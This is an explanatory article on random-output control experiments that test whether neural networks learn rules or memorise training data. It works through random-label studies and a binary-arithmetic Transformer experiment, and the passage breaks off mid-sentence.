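# Random-output control tasks: testing whether a neural network has learned a rule or memorised its training data

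## Rules, lookup tables and the idea of a random-output control

A random-output control is an experiment that helps show whether a neural network has learned a rule or memorised its training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the function's outputs match those in a set of examples. When the match is perfect, the weights may encode a procedure that also works for other inputs, or they may store each example separately. To help distinguish between these, researchers train an identical network on the same inputs with randomly drawn outputs, and compare how long each network takes to match its examples.

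One example is the addition table for the digits 0 to 9, which has 100 entries. Someone who has memorised it and someone who can add will both answer 13 to "6 + 7", so we can't distinguish them by asking about entries they have both practised. Suppose a network trains on 75 of the entries, its *training set*, while the other 25 are kept aside as a *held-out set*. An *epoch* is one pass through the training set. The network *fits* the training set once its accuracy there reaches a stated threshold, such as 95% or 100%, and its *fit time* is the number of epochs this takes. Its *held-out accuracy* is its accuracy on the other 25 entries.

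A *rule* is a procedure, such as column addition, that is shorter than the list of training examples and also gives correct outputs for inputs outside the list. A *lookup table* stores each training input with its output and gives no reliable answer for any other input. Both are always right on the 75 training entries. If "8 + 7" is among the other 25, the rule still gives 15, but any answer from the table would be a guess.

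Two common additions to training can make it harder for a network to store its training data. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen outputs inside the network to zero at each training step, and *weight decay* penalises large weights. Practitioners use both to improve performance on new data.

### The inference, step by step

For the addition table, a random-output control keeps the 75 pairs of digits and gives each pair a number drawn at random from 0 to 18. The pair 6 and 7 might get 2, and the pair 6 and 8 might get 17. The experimenter draws these numbers once, before training, so that each pair keeps the same answer in every epoch. If the numbers were redrawn each epoch, the network would have no fixed answers to memorise.

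1. Random outputs remove every rule. Almost certainly, no procedure much shorter than the list itself reproduces them.
2. A network that fits the random outputs must therefore have stored them in some form.
3. Its fit time shows how long this network, under this training procedure, needs to store that many outputs.
4. A lookup table works in the same way whatever outputs it holds. If the network could only store, the real outputs would take about as long to fit as the random ones.
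5. If the network fits the real outputs much sooner, storage alone is a poor explanation of that fit.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, drew this inference about a small network that had learned to add and multiply binary numbers. Step 4 rests on an intuition that Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) stated in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, that what a network memorises is irrelevant if it memorises by brute force. They defined memorisation as whatever networks do when they train on noise, and found that networks take different amounts of time to fit real data and noise.

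The conclusion in step 5 only rules out one explanation. It does not show which rule the network has found, or even whether that rule is the intended one. It also depends on two premises that the steps do not state.

One assumption behind the control is that the two tasks differ only in the rule. The addition table violates this. Among its 100 sums, 9 occurs ten times while 0 and 18 occur once each, whereas a uniform random draw spreads the outputs about evenly. A network that learns only how common each answer is therefore has an advantage on the real sums. Shuffling the real sums among the pairs would make the frequencies match. But it would also remove the pattern that neighbouring pairs have neighbouring sums, which a network could exploit without ever adding correctly.

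The other premise is that the speed of fitting indicates the kind of solution a network has found. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 update of the paper that made random-label experiments famous, reports that training stays easy even when the resulting network cannot possibly do well on new data. It concludes that what makes networks easy to train cannot be the same as what makes them generalise, that is, perform well on inputs from outside the training set. A quick fit alone is therefore not evidence of a rule. The difference in fit time between a real task and its control is somewhat stronger evidence, but the experimenter still has to argue that it comes from the kind of solution and not from some other feature of the outputs. If the real task takes as long to fit as its control, that does not show that the network memorised it, because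 the task may have a rule that is hard to find.

The word "alone" in step 5 also matters, because a network can compute and store at the same time. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on the correct labels of ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs. They also gave every photograph a random label and attached an extra layer to predict that label from the network's internal state, without influencing the rest of the network. By the end of training, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It failed when attached to an untrained network, so the classifier had picked up detail about individual photographs while learning the real categories. In a second network, trained on smaller images, dropout and weight decay both reduced the layer's accuracy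 on the random labels.

### From statistics to neural networks

The method descends from the randomisation tests of the 1930s. *On the term "randomization test"* (Hemerik, 2023) traces the term to a 1937 paper by the statistician Egon Pearson and the practice to Ronald Fisher's work of 1935 and slightly earlier. In its example, a clinical trial gives treatment A to five patients and treatment B to five others. The statistician computes the difference in outcomes between the two groups, then recomputes it for each of the 252 ways to divide the ten patients into such groups. If the treatments are equivalent, the actual difference should look ordinary among the 252. A difference more extreme than nearly all the others is evidence that the labels "A" and "B" carry information about the outcomes.

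For networks, the hypothesis under test is that the network only stores its training data. If so, the true outputs are just one arrangement among many and should take about as long to fit as the others. The parallel with clinical statistics is loose, because a clinical statistician can calculate a probability from a whole distribution of rearranged results, while a single randomised training set gives only one point of comparison. The term is also disputed. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) would reserve "randomization test" for experiments in which someone assigned the treatments at random, and nobody assigned the true labels of photographs that way.

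Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, brought the idea to modern networks. Their main data set was CIFAR-10, which holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each tiny and each in one of ten classes such as airplane, cat or ship. They trained the same networks, with unchanged settings, on several versions of it:

- the original images with their true labels;
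- the original images with random labels, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "airplane" throughout training;
- images with shuffled pixels, using one fixed shuffle for all images;
- images with a different shuffle for each image;
- pure noise in place of the images, with the same average brightness and spread.

They also varied the share of corrupted labels from none to all. Training on random labels did not fail or slow down badly, although they had expected it to. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for training without dropout, weight decay or similar aids. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

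| Network | Weights | Held-out accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Held-out accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

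With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the last column is what memorisation alone should produce. The networks also fitted the noise images. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on held-out images, where guessing gives 0.1%. Adding dropout and weight decay lowered the training accuracy only to 91.18%. Weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, so regularisation can prevent memorisation, but it did not do so in every network.

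Zhang and colleagues reported that random labels lengthened training only by "a small constant factor". In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) reran the experiment on CIFAR-10, measured the epochs needed for 95% training accuracy at several training-set sizes, and fitted a curve to the results. For very large training sets, the curve levels off at about 10 epochs with true labels and about 35 with random labels, a ratio of a little over three.

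Zhang and colleagues stressed how small that ratio is, arguing that these networks memorise so easily that nobody can assume they don't. But a random-output control needs the ratio to be large. On photographs, fit times therefore look like fairly weak evidence that a network has learned a rule, and a stronger case for using them has to come from tasks where the ratio is larger.

Attri and Guth also tested how the storing networks respond to new images. They trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same set of random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they grew more confident while disagreeing more with one another. If they had all given each new image the label of the closest training image, using the same measure of closeness, they would have agreed there too. Their answers on new images seem to be arbitrary results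 of the starting weights, which fits the definition of a lookup table well.

### Rademacher complexity and its empty bound

Random labels have a close counterpart in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when performance on a training set predicts performance on new data. The guiding idea, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents it, is that training performance is a reliable guide if the available classifiers cannot fit random noise well. Rademacher complexity measures how well they can. Take $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers $h$, each of which answers $+1$ or $-1$. Flip a fair coin for every input to get a sequence $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ of random labels, also $+1$ or $-1$. There are $2^n$ such sequences, all equally likely, and the complexity is

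$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{s} \; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}.$$

The product $s_i h(x_i)$ is $+1$ where the classifier matches the coin and $-1$ where it does not, so the fraction on the right measures how well the classifier matches the flips. The maximum is the best score that any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ reaches, and the sum over $s$, divided by $2^n$, averages that best score over all possible sequences of flips. The complexity is 0 if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a single classifier, because matches and mismatches cancel on average, and 1 if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect match for every sequence.

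The theory uses this number to bound the error rate on new data. In the version that Becker and colleagues give for two classes, that error rate is, with high probability, at most the training error plus the Rademacher complexity plus a small term that shrinks as the training set grows. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the small term is about 0.018. If a network fits its training set perfectly and could have fitted any random labels just as well, the bound is 0 + 1 + 0.018, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. The experiments tried only a few random labellings, while the formula averages over all of them, so the value of 1 is an extrapolation, though a modest one. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any outputs on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that comes to about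 102,000 weights, and their smallest network had more than a million.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random-label experiment rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can represent. If the reachable classifiers formed a simple set, training error and error on new data would have to be close together. With random labels, error on new data is bound to be high, so training error would also be high, but in the experiment it was almost zero.

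A network's ability to fit random outputs does not imply that it stores real data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly concludes that the experiments show only that bounds based on what an architecture can fit are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and denies that there was ever a puzzle. His simplest example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. The same model fits pure noise exactly and finds a reasonable curve when the data have a simple shape. Older mathematical guarantees cover this behaviour, because they depend on how simple the solution is rather than on everything the model might have fitted. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, objects that experiments with shuffled labels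 prove that networks can memorise but give no insight into the mixture of learning and memorisation in a network trained on the real labels. Comparing fit times is an indirect attempt to get some of that insight.

### What held-out accuracy shows without a control

Testing the network on held-out examples is often enough. If a network trains on 75 sums and then answers all 25 others correctly, it cannot be a lookup table, because a table would have no entries for those 25. This test needs no random-output control, and it gives firmer evidence than any comparison of fit times could.

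Low or middling scores are harder to interpret. The network with one hidden layer in the table above fitted every true label but got only half of the new images right. It may have stored many of its examples, or found patterns that hold only in the training images. Chaibub Neto points out that even a well-trained network will fail on held-out data that lack the structure it learned.

High held-out accuracy can also mislead, at least on tasks where similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Zhang and colleagues built a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that keeps all its training images and classifies a new one by its weighted similarity to each of them. It misclassified only 1.2% of held-out digits. The classifier is more than a lookup table, but it is not a rule shorter than the data, and held-out accuracy alone would not distinguish it from a method that had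 found something more compact. Its fit times would raise the suspicion that it had not found such a rule, because the weights come from solving one system of linear equations, and a standard direct solution takes the same work whether the labels are true or random.

The control is also informative when no data can be held out. If a network trains on all 100 entries of the addition table, we can still compare how long it takes to fit the real sums with how long it takes to fit random outputs. Maltoni and Ferrara make the same point about their binary sums, arguing that the comparison counts "even if we only consider the accuracy on the training set". Without held-out accuracy, the argument depends entirely on the two unstated premises.

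## The binary arithmetic experiment, step by step

In 2023, Maltoni and Ferrara posted a paper on how a language model does arithmetic, which the journal *Neural Networks* published in 2024. The random-output control takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper, but it makes a good worked example because the experiment is small and shows a large effect. Training took 8 minutes for addition and 46 for multiplication on one graphics card. The random outputs took far longer to fit than the real ones, well beyond the factor of about three that Attri and Guth found on photographs.

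### The task, the data and the network

The network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 127 in binary and outputs their sum or product, also in binary. Each number takes seven bits, so the input is a string of 15 *tokens* (the symbols a language model reads and writes): seven bits for the first number, a sign for the operation and seven bits for the second number. Sums need eight output bits and products need fourteen. Zeros fill any unused places, so the length never varies.

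The bits run from least to most significant, the reverse of the usual order. The number 6 is 0110000, 7 is 1110000, and the correct answer to 6 + 7 is 10110000, or 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. People adding on paper also start with the least significant digit, because carries move from lower places to higher ones.

There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of numbers. Maltoni and Ferrara generated all of them, put a random three quarters (12,288) in the training set and held out the other 4,096. They trained one network on the sums and another on the products. For the control, they kept the addition inputs and replaced every sum with eight random bits.

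The network was a Transformer, the kind used in today's language models. Six encoder layers processed the input, and six decoder layers wrote the output one token at a time, using the input and the output so far. The network had about 701,000 weights, which started at random values, with no pretraining on text. Dropout was 0.1, and the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was 0.0001. Each update used 128 examples, so one epoch took 96 updates.

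*Token accuracy* is the share of output bits that the network gets right, and *sequence accuracy* is the share of examples for which it gets every output bit right. Guessing each bit at random would give a token accuracy of 50% but a sequence accuracy of only 1 in 256, or 0.4%, on eight-bit outputs.

### The results

| | Addition | Multiplication | Random outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length in bits | 8 | 14 | 8 |
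| Length of the training run, in epochs | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Epochs to 95% held-out sequence accuracy | 39 | 137 | never |
| Final held-out sequence accuracy | 100% | 98.9% | no gain during training |
| Final training sequence accuracy | close to held-out | close to held-out | 87.8% |

The paper gives two sets of training times for the real tasks, which can look inconsistent. In the text, the network learns addition in fewer than 50 epochs and multiplication in about 250, while a table lists 39 and 137. The smaller figures are the epochs at which held-out sequence accuracy reached 95%. The larger ones are the lengths of the full training runs, which Maltoni and Ferrara also use to estimate the computation required. Over the remaining 113 epochs, accuracy on multiplication rose from 95% to about 99%.

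An earlier version of the paper listed 29 and 141 epochs for the same network and threshold, so the exact values mean little. Still, a shift of ten epochs is small compared with the 1,000 epochs that the control ran for.

The figures 39 and 137 refer to held-out accuracy, so they are not strictly fit times. They are reasonable substitutes here because the training and held-out curves almost overlap, with none of the delay known as grokking.

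Dividing 1,000 epochs by the lengths of the real runs gives ratios of 20 for addition and 4 for multiplication. Both are lower bounds because the random run stopped at 87.8%, so its time to reach any higher threshold is unknown but above 1,000 epochs (statisticians call such a run *censored*). The addition ratio is also a lower bound because addition took less than 50 epochs. With the 95% threshold, the bounds rise to about 26 (1,000/39) for addition and about 7 (1,000/137) for multiplication.

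We cannot tell from the data how far above these bounds the true ratios lie, because the random run might have reached 95% a few hundred epochs later or levelled off below that. Using 87.8% as the threshold avoids this problem. The control took about 1,000 epochs to reach that level and addition had passed it by epoch 39, so the ratio is at least about 25. However, this threshold comes from the result, and an experimenter should choose one in advance.

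### How close the control came to finishing

A sequence accuracy of 87.8% may sound as if the network was still far from storing its training set. It was closer than that. If errors in different bits are independent and each bit is right with probability $p$, then all eight are right with probability $p^8$, so

$$p = 0.878^{1/8} \approx 0.984.$$

The network would then have got about 98.4% of individual bits right. It reproduced roughly 10,800 of the 12,288 random outputs in full and made at least one mistake in each of the other 1,500 or so.

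Independence is only an assumption. Token accuracy could be at most 98.5%, if every faulty output had exactly one wrong bit. It would be lower if errors clustered, which is plausible when the network writes each bit after reading its earlier ones. If the first mistake were equally likely at each of the eight places, and every later bit were equally likely to be right or wrong, token accuracy would be about 96%.

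On any of these assumptions, the network stored most of the random outputs under these settings, but slowly. This matters because a network that could not store them at all would fail the control for a reason that has little to do with how it learned addition.

### Why addition was so much faster

Maltoni and Ferrara attribute the slow fit to the discontinuity of the random mapping, in which two very similar inputs can have completely different outputs. But binary addition is discontinuous too, as they point out. In their example, 1 + 126 gives 127, which is 11111110 with the least significant bit first. Changing one input bit gives 1 + 127 = 128, or 00000001, which flips all eight output bits. They use this to argue that a network could not solve addition by smoothly interpolating between similar inputs. If discontinuity alone made a task slow to fit, addition should have been slow too.

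To measure how much the two tasks differ in this respect, they flipped some of the 14 input bits for every pair of numbers and counted how many of the 8 output bits changed. Averaging their percentages, one flipped input bit changes about 1.9 output bits, two change 2.9 and five change 4.0. With random outputs, the average is 4 however many input bits flip. Addition is therefore smoother than the control when inputs differ by only one or two bits, but no smoother when they differ by five.

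That smoothness could help a network a little. If it answered each sum by copying the answer to an input pair that differs by one bit, it would get about 77% of single bits right, compared with 50% for random outputs. But it would never get a whole sum right, because changing one input bit always changes the sum. So copying from neighbours does not explain a sequence accuracy of 100%.

A better explanation is that each bit of a sum depends on very little information. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) makes this point about decimal addition. If a network writes the least significant digit first, each new digit depends only on the two input digits at that place and the carry from the previous place.

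The tokens do not include the carry, but in binary the network can recover it from the input and output bits at the previous place. If both input bits were 1, the carry is 1, and if both were 0, the carry is 0. If they differed, the carry is the opposite of the output bit. For 6 + 7, the input bits at the first place are 0 and 1 and the output bit is 1, so nothing carries over. At the second place, both input bits are 1, the output bit is 0, and a 1 carries over to the third.

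Each new bit therefore depends on at most five visible tokens. These have 32 possible combinations, and the same table of 32 answers works at every place in the middle of the number. The control has no such table, because its training set contains 12,288 × 8 = 98,304 independent random output bits, and the network needs all 14 input bits to find the right one.

This account also fits the slower learning of multiplication. A bit of the product can depend on every input bit at the same or a lower position, so no window of five tokens is enough. Maltoni and Ferrara similarly say that multiplication is learned more slowly because it is more non-linear and its output is longer.

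They also ran an experiment that separates the two explanations, although they don't present it that way. When they retrained the network with the most significant bit first, both operations took many more epochs to learn and the learning curves became less stable. Reversing the bits doesn't change the discontinuity, because the same number of output bits changes for every change of input, but it does remove the chance to build each bit from the ones before it. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* reports a similar effect on three-digit decimal sums. With the usual order, most significant digit first, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85% even with 10,000 examples, whereas with the least significant digit first the model learned to add perfectly.

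Digit order should make no difference to the control, because random bits in reverse are still random. The ratio of fit times would therefore be smaller with the usual digit order, even though the rule is still addition, so a large ratio partly reflects how well the notation suits the network.

### "A computational approach (or algorithm)"

Maltoni and Ferrara conclude from the network's slow fit to the random outputs that exhaustive memorisation is much harder for it than addition or multiplication. They therefore assume that, for addition and multiplication, the network found "a computational approach (or algorithm)" that makes the output easier to predict.

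The evidence for the statement about memorisation is good. On addition, the difference is so large that no plausible threshold would reverse it. The network also answered all the held-out sums correctly, so we hardly need the control to conclude that it did not simply store the sums it was trained on.

A network could also store the sums more compactly than in a plain list. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a table that treated 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as one entry would need about 7,700 entries for the training set instead of 12,288. A network storing such a table might well fit its training data sooner than one trained on the control, in which the two orders have unrelated outputs. The table would also get about 74% of the held-out sums right, because the training set contains the same sum in reverse order for about three quarters of them. The actual network did much better than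 that, so it had more than such a table. But the symmetry could still explain some of the difference in how quickly the networks fit their training data. A control in which both orders share one random output would show how much.

The inference from "not memorised" to "algorithm" is weaker. The word "algorithm" suggests a procedure like the one in a computer's processor, which adds bit by bit and passes the carry along. Maltoni and Ferrara consider this possibility but argue instead that the network turns the bits into internal representations of the numbers' sizes, computes with those as a curve-fitting program would, and turns the result back into bits. Their evidence comes from other experiments, in which they held out whole regions of inputs, compared distances between internal states and removed information about the numbers' values. The random-output control cannot distinguish between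 the two accounts, since a bit-by-bit procedure and a fitted curve would both outperform memorisation.

These are not the only candidates. Nikankin et al. (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that several large language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, rather than with a robust algorithm or memorisation. Those models are far larger and were trained on text, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it does show that ruling out memorisation leaves more than one option. The control can support little more than the vaguer half of the quoted phrase, "a computational approach".

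### What one control run leaves open

Products have 14 output bits but the control's random outputs have only 8, so a control matched to multiplication would contain 75% more random bits and would presumably take longer to fit. Multiplication is also scored more strictly, because a network with 98.4% token accuracy gets about 88% of 8-bit sequences right but only about 80% of 14-bit ones. For both reasons, the ratio of 4 probably understates the difference.

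Another mismatch works in the opposite direction. Each bit of a sum is 0 or 1 about equally often, as in the control, but the bits of a product are less balanced. The lowest bit, for example, is 1 only when both numbers are odd, which happens for a quarter of the pairs. As with the uneven sums in the decimal addition table, the network can use these frequencies to guess better than it could on the control's random bits, though not well enough to reach 95% sequence accuracy. A control with 14 bits drawn at the frequencies found in real products would correct both mismatches.

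Maltoni and Ferrara also varied the network, but only for the real tasks. With one attention head (the part that moves information between tokens) instead of eight, the network reached 95% accuracy on addition in 25 epochs instead of 39, but multiplication took 225 epochs instead of 137. Halving the width of the internal representation slowed both tasks, to 66 epochs for addition and 309 for multiplication. Without information about each token's position, the network learned neither operation, and its held-out accuracy after 1,000 epochs was 2.4% for addition and 1.8% for multiplication.

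They repeated the arithmetic with nanoGPT, a decoder-only Transformer with 298,000 weights. It learned both operations in fewer epochs than the original network, but its learning rate was 0.001, ten times higher. They report no random-output run for nanoGPT. If a higher learning rate also speeds up memorisation, the figure of 1,000 epochs may reflect the original network's low learning rate as much as the difficulty of memorising.

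Network size could matter even more. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small Transformers of many widths on division modulo a prime number (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock) and on random data of matching size. Larger networks needed fewer epochs for both, but the time to fit random data fell more steeply. Small networks reached 99% held-out accuracy on division sooner than 99% training accuracy on random data, but above a certain size the order reversed. Their task and networks differ from those of Maltoni and Ferrara, so that size does not carry over to the binary arithmetic experiment. But the pattern means a ratio measured at 701,000 weights may shrink considerably in a larger network, and could even fall below 1, without any change in the rule.

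Dropout also complicates the measurement. Song and Ye measured each epoch's training accuracy with dropout on. When they scored the same kinds of run with dropout off, the number of epochs needed to fit the random data fell by a factor of 2 to 14. A change in scoring can therefore change a control's fit time by more than the ratio of 4 for multiplication. The ratio for addition is larger, but not large enough to ignore the effect of scoring.

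### The deductive-logic paper without a random control

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, asked a similar question about logic but did not reuse the random-output control. Their network read five statements of the form "A implies B" and had to decide whether a sixth followed from them. After training on 3,072 examples that spelled out the chain of steps before the verdict, it answered held-out examples almost perfectly.

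They argue against memorisation here on the grounds that there are about 469 billion possible examples, so a small training set could cover only a tiny part of them. This repeats the argument from held-out accuracy. They also contrast the result with their earlier work, in which the network behaved more like "a statistical regressor" than a follower of symbolic rules. That description is quite different from the "algorithm" of the original conclusion.

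The paper does contain a case of memorisation without random outputs. A network trained to give only the verdict, without the chain of steps, reached close to 100% accuracy on the training set but did little better than guessing on held-out examples, even with 150,000 training examples. It had memorised the correct answers even though they followed a rule.

An earlier version of their data set led to a different failure. A small network learned to give correct verdicts without the chain of steps by counting the distinct letters in the input, which worked because the false examples always had one more than the true ones. Before inspection, it had appeared to be reasoning. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the shortcut, since the held-out examples had the same flaw. A random-output control would probably not have revealed it either, because counting letters is surely easier than storing 36,864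 arbitrary verdicts.

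## Building the control task: what to randomise and what to keep the same

Maltoni and Ferrara's control for binary addition removed the rule, but it also changed how often each output occurred and gave 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 unrelated answers. Either change could account for part of the gap in fit time. An experimenter can avoid most such changes when designing the control, and which ones they avoid determines what the comparison measures.

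### Fresh random outputs or shuffled real ones

The experimenter can either draw new outputs at random, with each equally likely, or shuffle the real outputs among the inputs. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every output the same, so output frequencies can't explain a difference in how long the network takes to fit the real and control tasks.

Entropy measures how large the mismatch is without shuffling. If a share $p(y)$ of the examples has output $y$, the average number of bits needed to specify an output is

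$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

Eight uniformly random bits have an entropy of 8 bits. The sums of two numbers from 0 to 127 are less evenly spread, because 128 different pairs add up to 127 but only one pair adds up to 0, so their entropy is about 7.72 bits. Over the 12,288 training examples, the total is about 94,900 bits for the real sums and 98,304 for the control. This 3.5% difference is tiny compared with the 20-fold difference in fit time. The mismatch would be larger for multiplication. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so there are at most 8,256 different products, which limits the entropy to about 13 bits even though the output has 14.

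Shuffling also preserves relationships between the bits of an output. The two highest bits of a sum differ when the sum is from 64 to 191, which happens in exactly 75% of the 16,384 cases. A network that has just written the second-highest bit can guess the highest with 75% accuracy without reading either number. Drawing each bit separately would destroy this relationship, even if each bit kept its real frequency.

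A mismatch in output frequencies between the real task and its control tends to show early in training. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, 2024) trained language models repeatedly on random strings of up to 1,024 letters. Most of the models first learned which letters occurred and how often. Their accuracy rose to about what guessing from those frequencies would achieve, and stayed there for some epochs before they began to memorise the string. If accuracy on the real task and the control levels off at different values early in training, their outputs probably have different frequencies.

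Speicher and colleagues found that models took longer to memorise strings with lower entropy, even though there is less to store. They started with higher accuracy on strings made from two or four letters but took longest to reach 100% on them, and two models did not get there within 100 epochs. The result was similar when the strings used all 26 letters but had lower entropy because "a" was more common. The models were continuing a single string rather than giving the right output for each of thousands of inputs, so the finding may not carry over. Still, it makes it risky to leave the output frequencies unmatched and correct for them afterwards.

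Some shuffled outputs will be correct by chance. For the binary sums, this happens in about 0.5% of the training examples, or 64 of them. Redrawing these would make the outputs depend on the inputs again. With only two possible outputs, it would turn the control into the real task with the answers swapped, which still follows a rule.

It is safer to make several independent shuffles than to rely on one, because random data contain accidental patterns, especially in small data sets, and these could make a random-output control faster to fit. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) studied a task with rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result, but in a random sample of rows a single cell will often predict it slightly better than chance. They compared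 two training sets of 2,000 rows with identical outputs, one of which they had balanced to remove these accidental relationships from the first step. The network took longer on average to fit the balanced set. Balancing also changed other properties of the inputs, so this is only moderate evidence that the accidental patterns helped the network fit the other set.

### Fixed outputs, and a run that reshuffles them

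The random outputs have to stay the same throughout training. An easy mistake is to let the program draw a new output each time it loads an example. Training accuracy then stays flat and the control never reaches the threshold. This would look like very strong evidence that the network learned a rule on the real task, although the control had given it no fixed outputs to memorise.

Deliberately reshuffling the random labels every epoch is a useful second check. Becker and colleagues trained an extra layer to predict a random label for every photograph, and also used that layer to discourage memorisation. They added a penalty that changed the rest of the network whenever the layer predicted a random label correctly. At the best setting, this raised accuracy on new ImageNet photographs by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. To find out whether reduced memorisation was the cause, they repeated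 the experiment with labels that they reshuffled every epoch. The layer's accuracy stayed at about the level of guessing, 1 in 100,000, and accuracy on new photographs did not improve, so the penalty helped only when the labels could be memorised.

A reshuffled run should do no better than a network that always gives the most common output. That network's sequence accuracy would be about 0.4% with eight uniform bits and about 0.8% with shuffled sums, where the most common sum is 127. Accuracy clearly above these levels points to a fault in the experiment. The network might have access to the output it should predict, or the program might score each example just after training on it. The same fault would distort the fit time of the ordinary control.

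### Symmetries that a lookup table can exploit

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, tested how much small Transformers could memorise. Their real task was addition modulo 113. For the control, they replaced the sums with random labels, giving $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ the same label, and trained on all 12,769 pairs. Larger networks memorised more of the pairs, and repeated runs gave very similar results.

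The shared labels nearly halve the information the network has to store, from about 87,100 bits to about 43,900. There are only 6,441 pairs if order is ignored, and each label has 113 possible values, so it takes about 6.82 bits.

For binary addition, the training set covers about 7,700 pairs if order is ignored. Giving both orders the same random output would reduce the control's random output from 98,304 bits to about 61,700. The original control's training curve would not show that it lacked the symmetry, but running both versions would show whether this matters. If the symmetric control fits much sooner, the network can exploit the symmetry, and some of the advantage attributed to the rule in the original comparison came from the symmetry.

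A symmetric control also needs a different split between training and held-out examples. Under a random split, most held-out pairs also appear in the training set in reverse order, so the control's held-out accuracy could rise even though its outputs are random. Putting both orders of each pair in the same set prevents this and also makes the held-out test of real addition harder.

The control cannot keep every regularity, because the rule itself consists of regularities. For example, the pairs (5, 9) and (6, 8) have the same sum. If the control gave one random output to all pairs with the same sum, there would be only 255 outputs to store, or 2,040 bits. A network could solve this task by adding the numbers and looking up the output assigned to their sum, so the control would contain most of the rule it was meant to remove. A reasonable policy is to keep a regularity if exploiting it would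 still count as memorisation. Ignoring the order of two numbers is a fairly clear case, but others will require judgement, and different choices will give different ratios.

### Randomising the inputs, or only some of the outputs

Most controls keep the real inputs, but Song and Ye randomised the inputs as well. Each example in their division task has four tokens: a number, a division sign, another number and an equals sign. In their random data, each of the four tokens could be any symbol in the vocabulary. They warn that the two tasks can differ in difficulty even when they contain the same amount of information. Two real examples differ in at most two tokens, whereas two random ones usually differ in all four, so the network may find the random examples easier to tell apart. That would shorten the control's fit time for reasons unrelated to the outputs.

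Random inputs are more useful for measuring how much a network can store, because the experimenter can generate as many examples as needed. To compare fit times, it is better to keep the real inputs, which avoids an unnecessary difference between the real task and the control.

Randomising only a share of the outputs leads to a different experiment. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes what happened when researchers did this with modular addition. The result depended on the share of corrupted labels, the size of the training set and the amount of regularisation:

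- With some settings, the network answered nearly all held-out examples correctly but memorised only some of the corrupted training labels. For the others, it gave the true sum, although training had penalised that answer.
- With other settings, it gave the true sum for almost all the corrupted examples. If 30% of the labels were corrupted, for example, training accuracy would level off at about 70% while held-out accuracy reached 100%.
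- With very many corrupted labels or very little training data, it memorised everything and did no better than guessing on held-out examples.

Corrupting only some of the labels can show whether the network uses the rule or the stored answers when both are available, but it makes fit time hard to interpret. In an ordinary control, a run that never reaches 95% training accuracy suggests that the network has difficulty memorising. With 30% of the labels corrupted, the same result could mean that the network has learned the rule so well that it ignores the wrong labels. The experimenter therefore has to report accuracy on the corrupted and uncorrupted examples separately.

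### Matching the information and checking that it fits

If $n$ examples each have one of $V$ equally likely outputs, a network needs

$$K = n \log_2 V$$

bits to store them all. When the outputs are not equally likely, their entropy $H$ replaces $\log_2 V$. A control should match the real outputs in this respect, and the network has to be large enough to hold it. Otherwise, training accuracy will level off below the threshold, however long the run continues.

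In *How much can language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of language models by training them on random data. Random data has no pattern to generalise from, so anything a model learned about it had to be memorised. The amount memorised grew with the size of the data set until the model reached its capacity. After training hundreds of GPT-style models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers), they estimated this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

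Song and Ye adapted this method to tasks with a fixed set of possible outputs. If the network gives probability $p_i$ to the correct output of example $i$, the amount it has stored is

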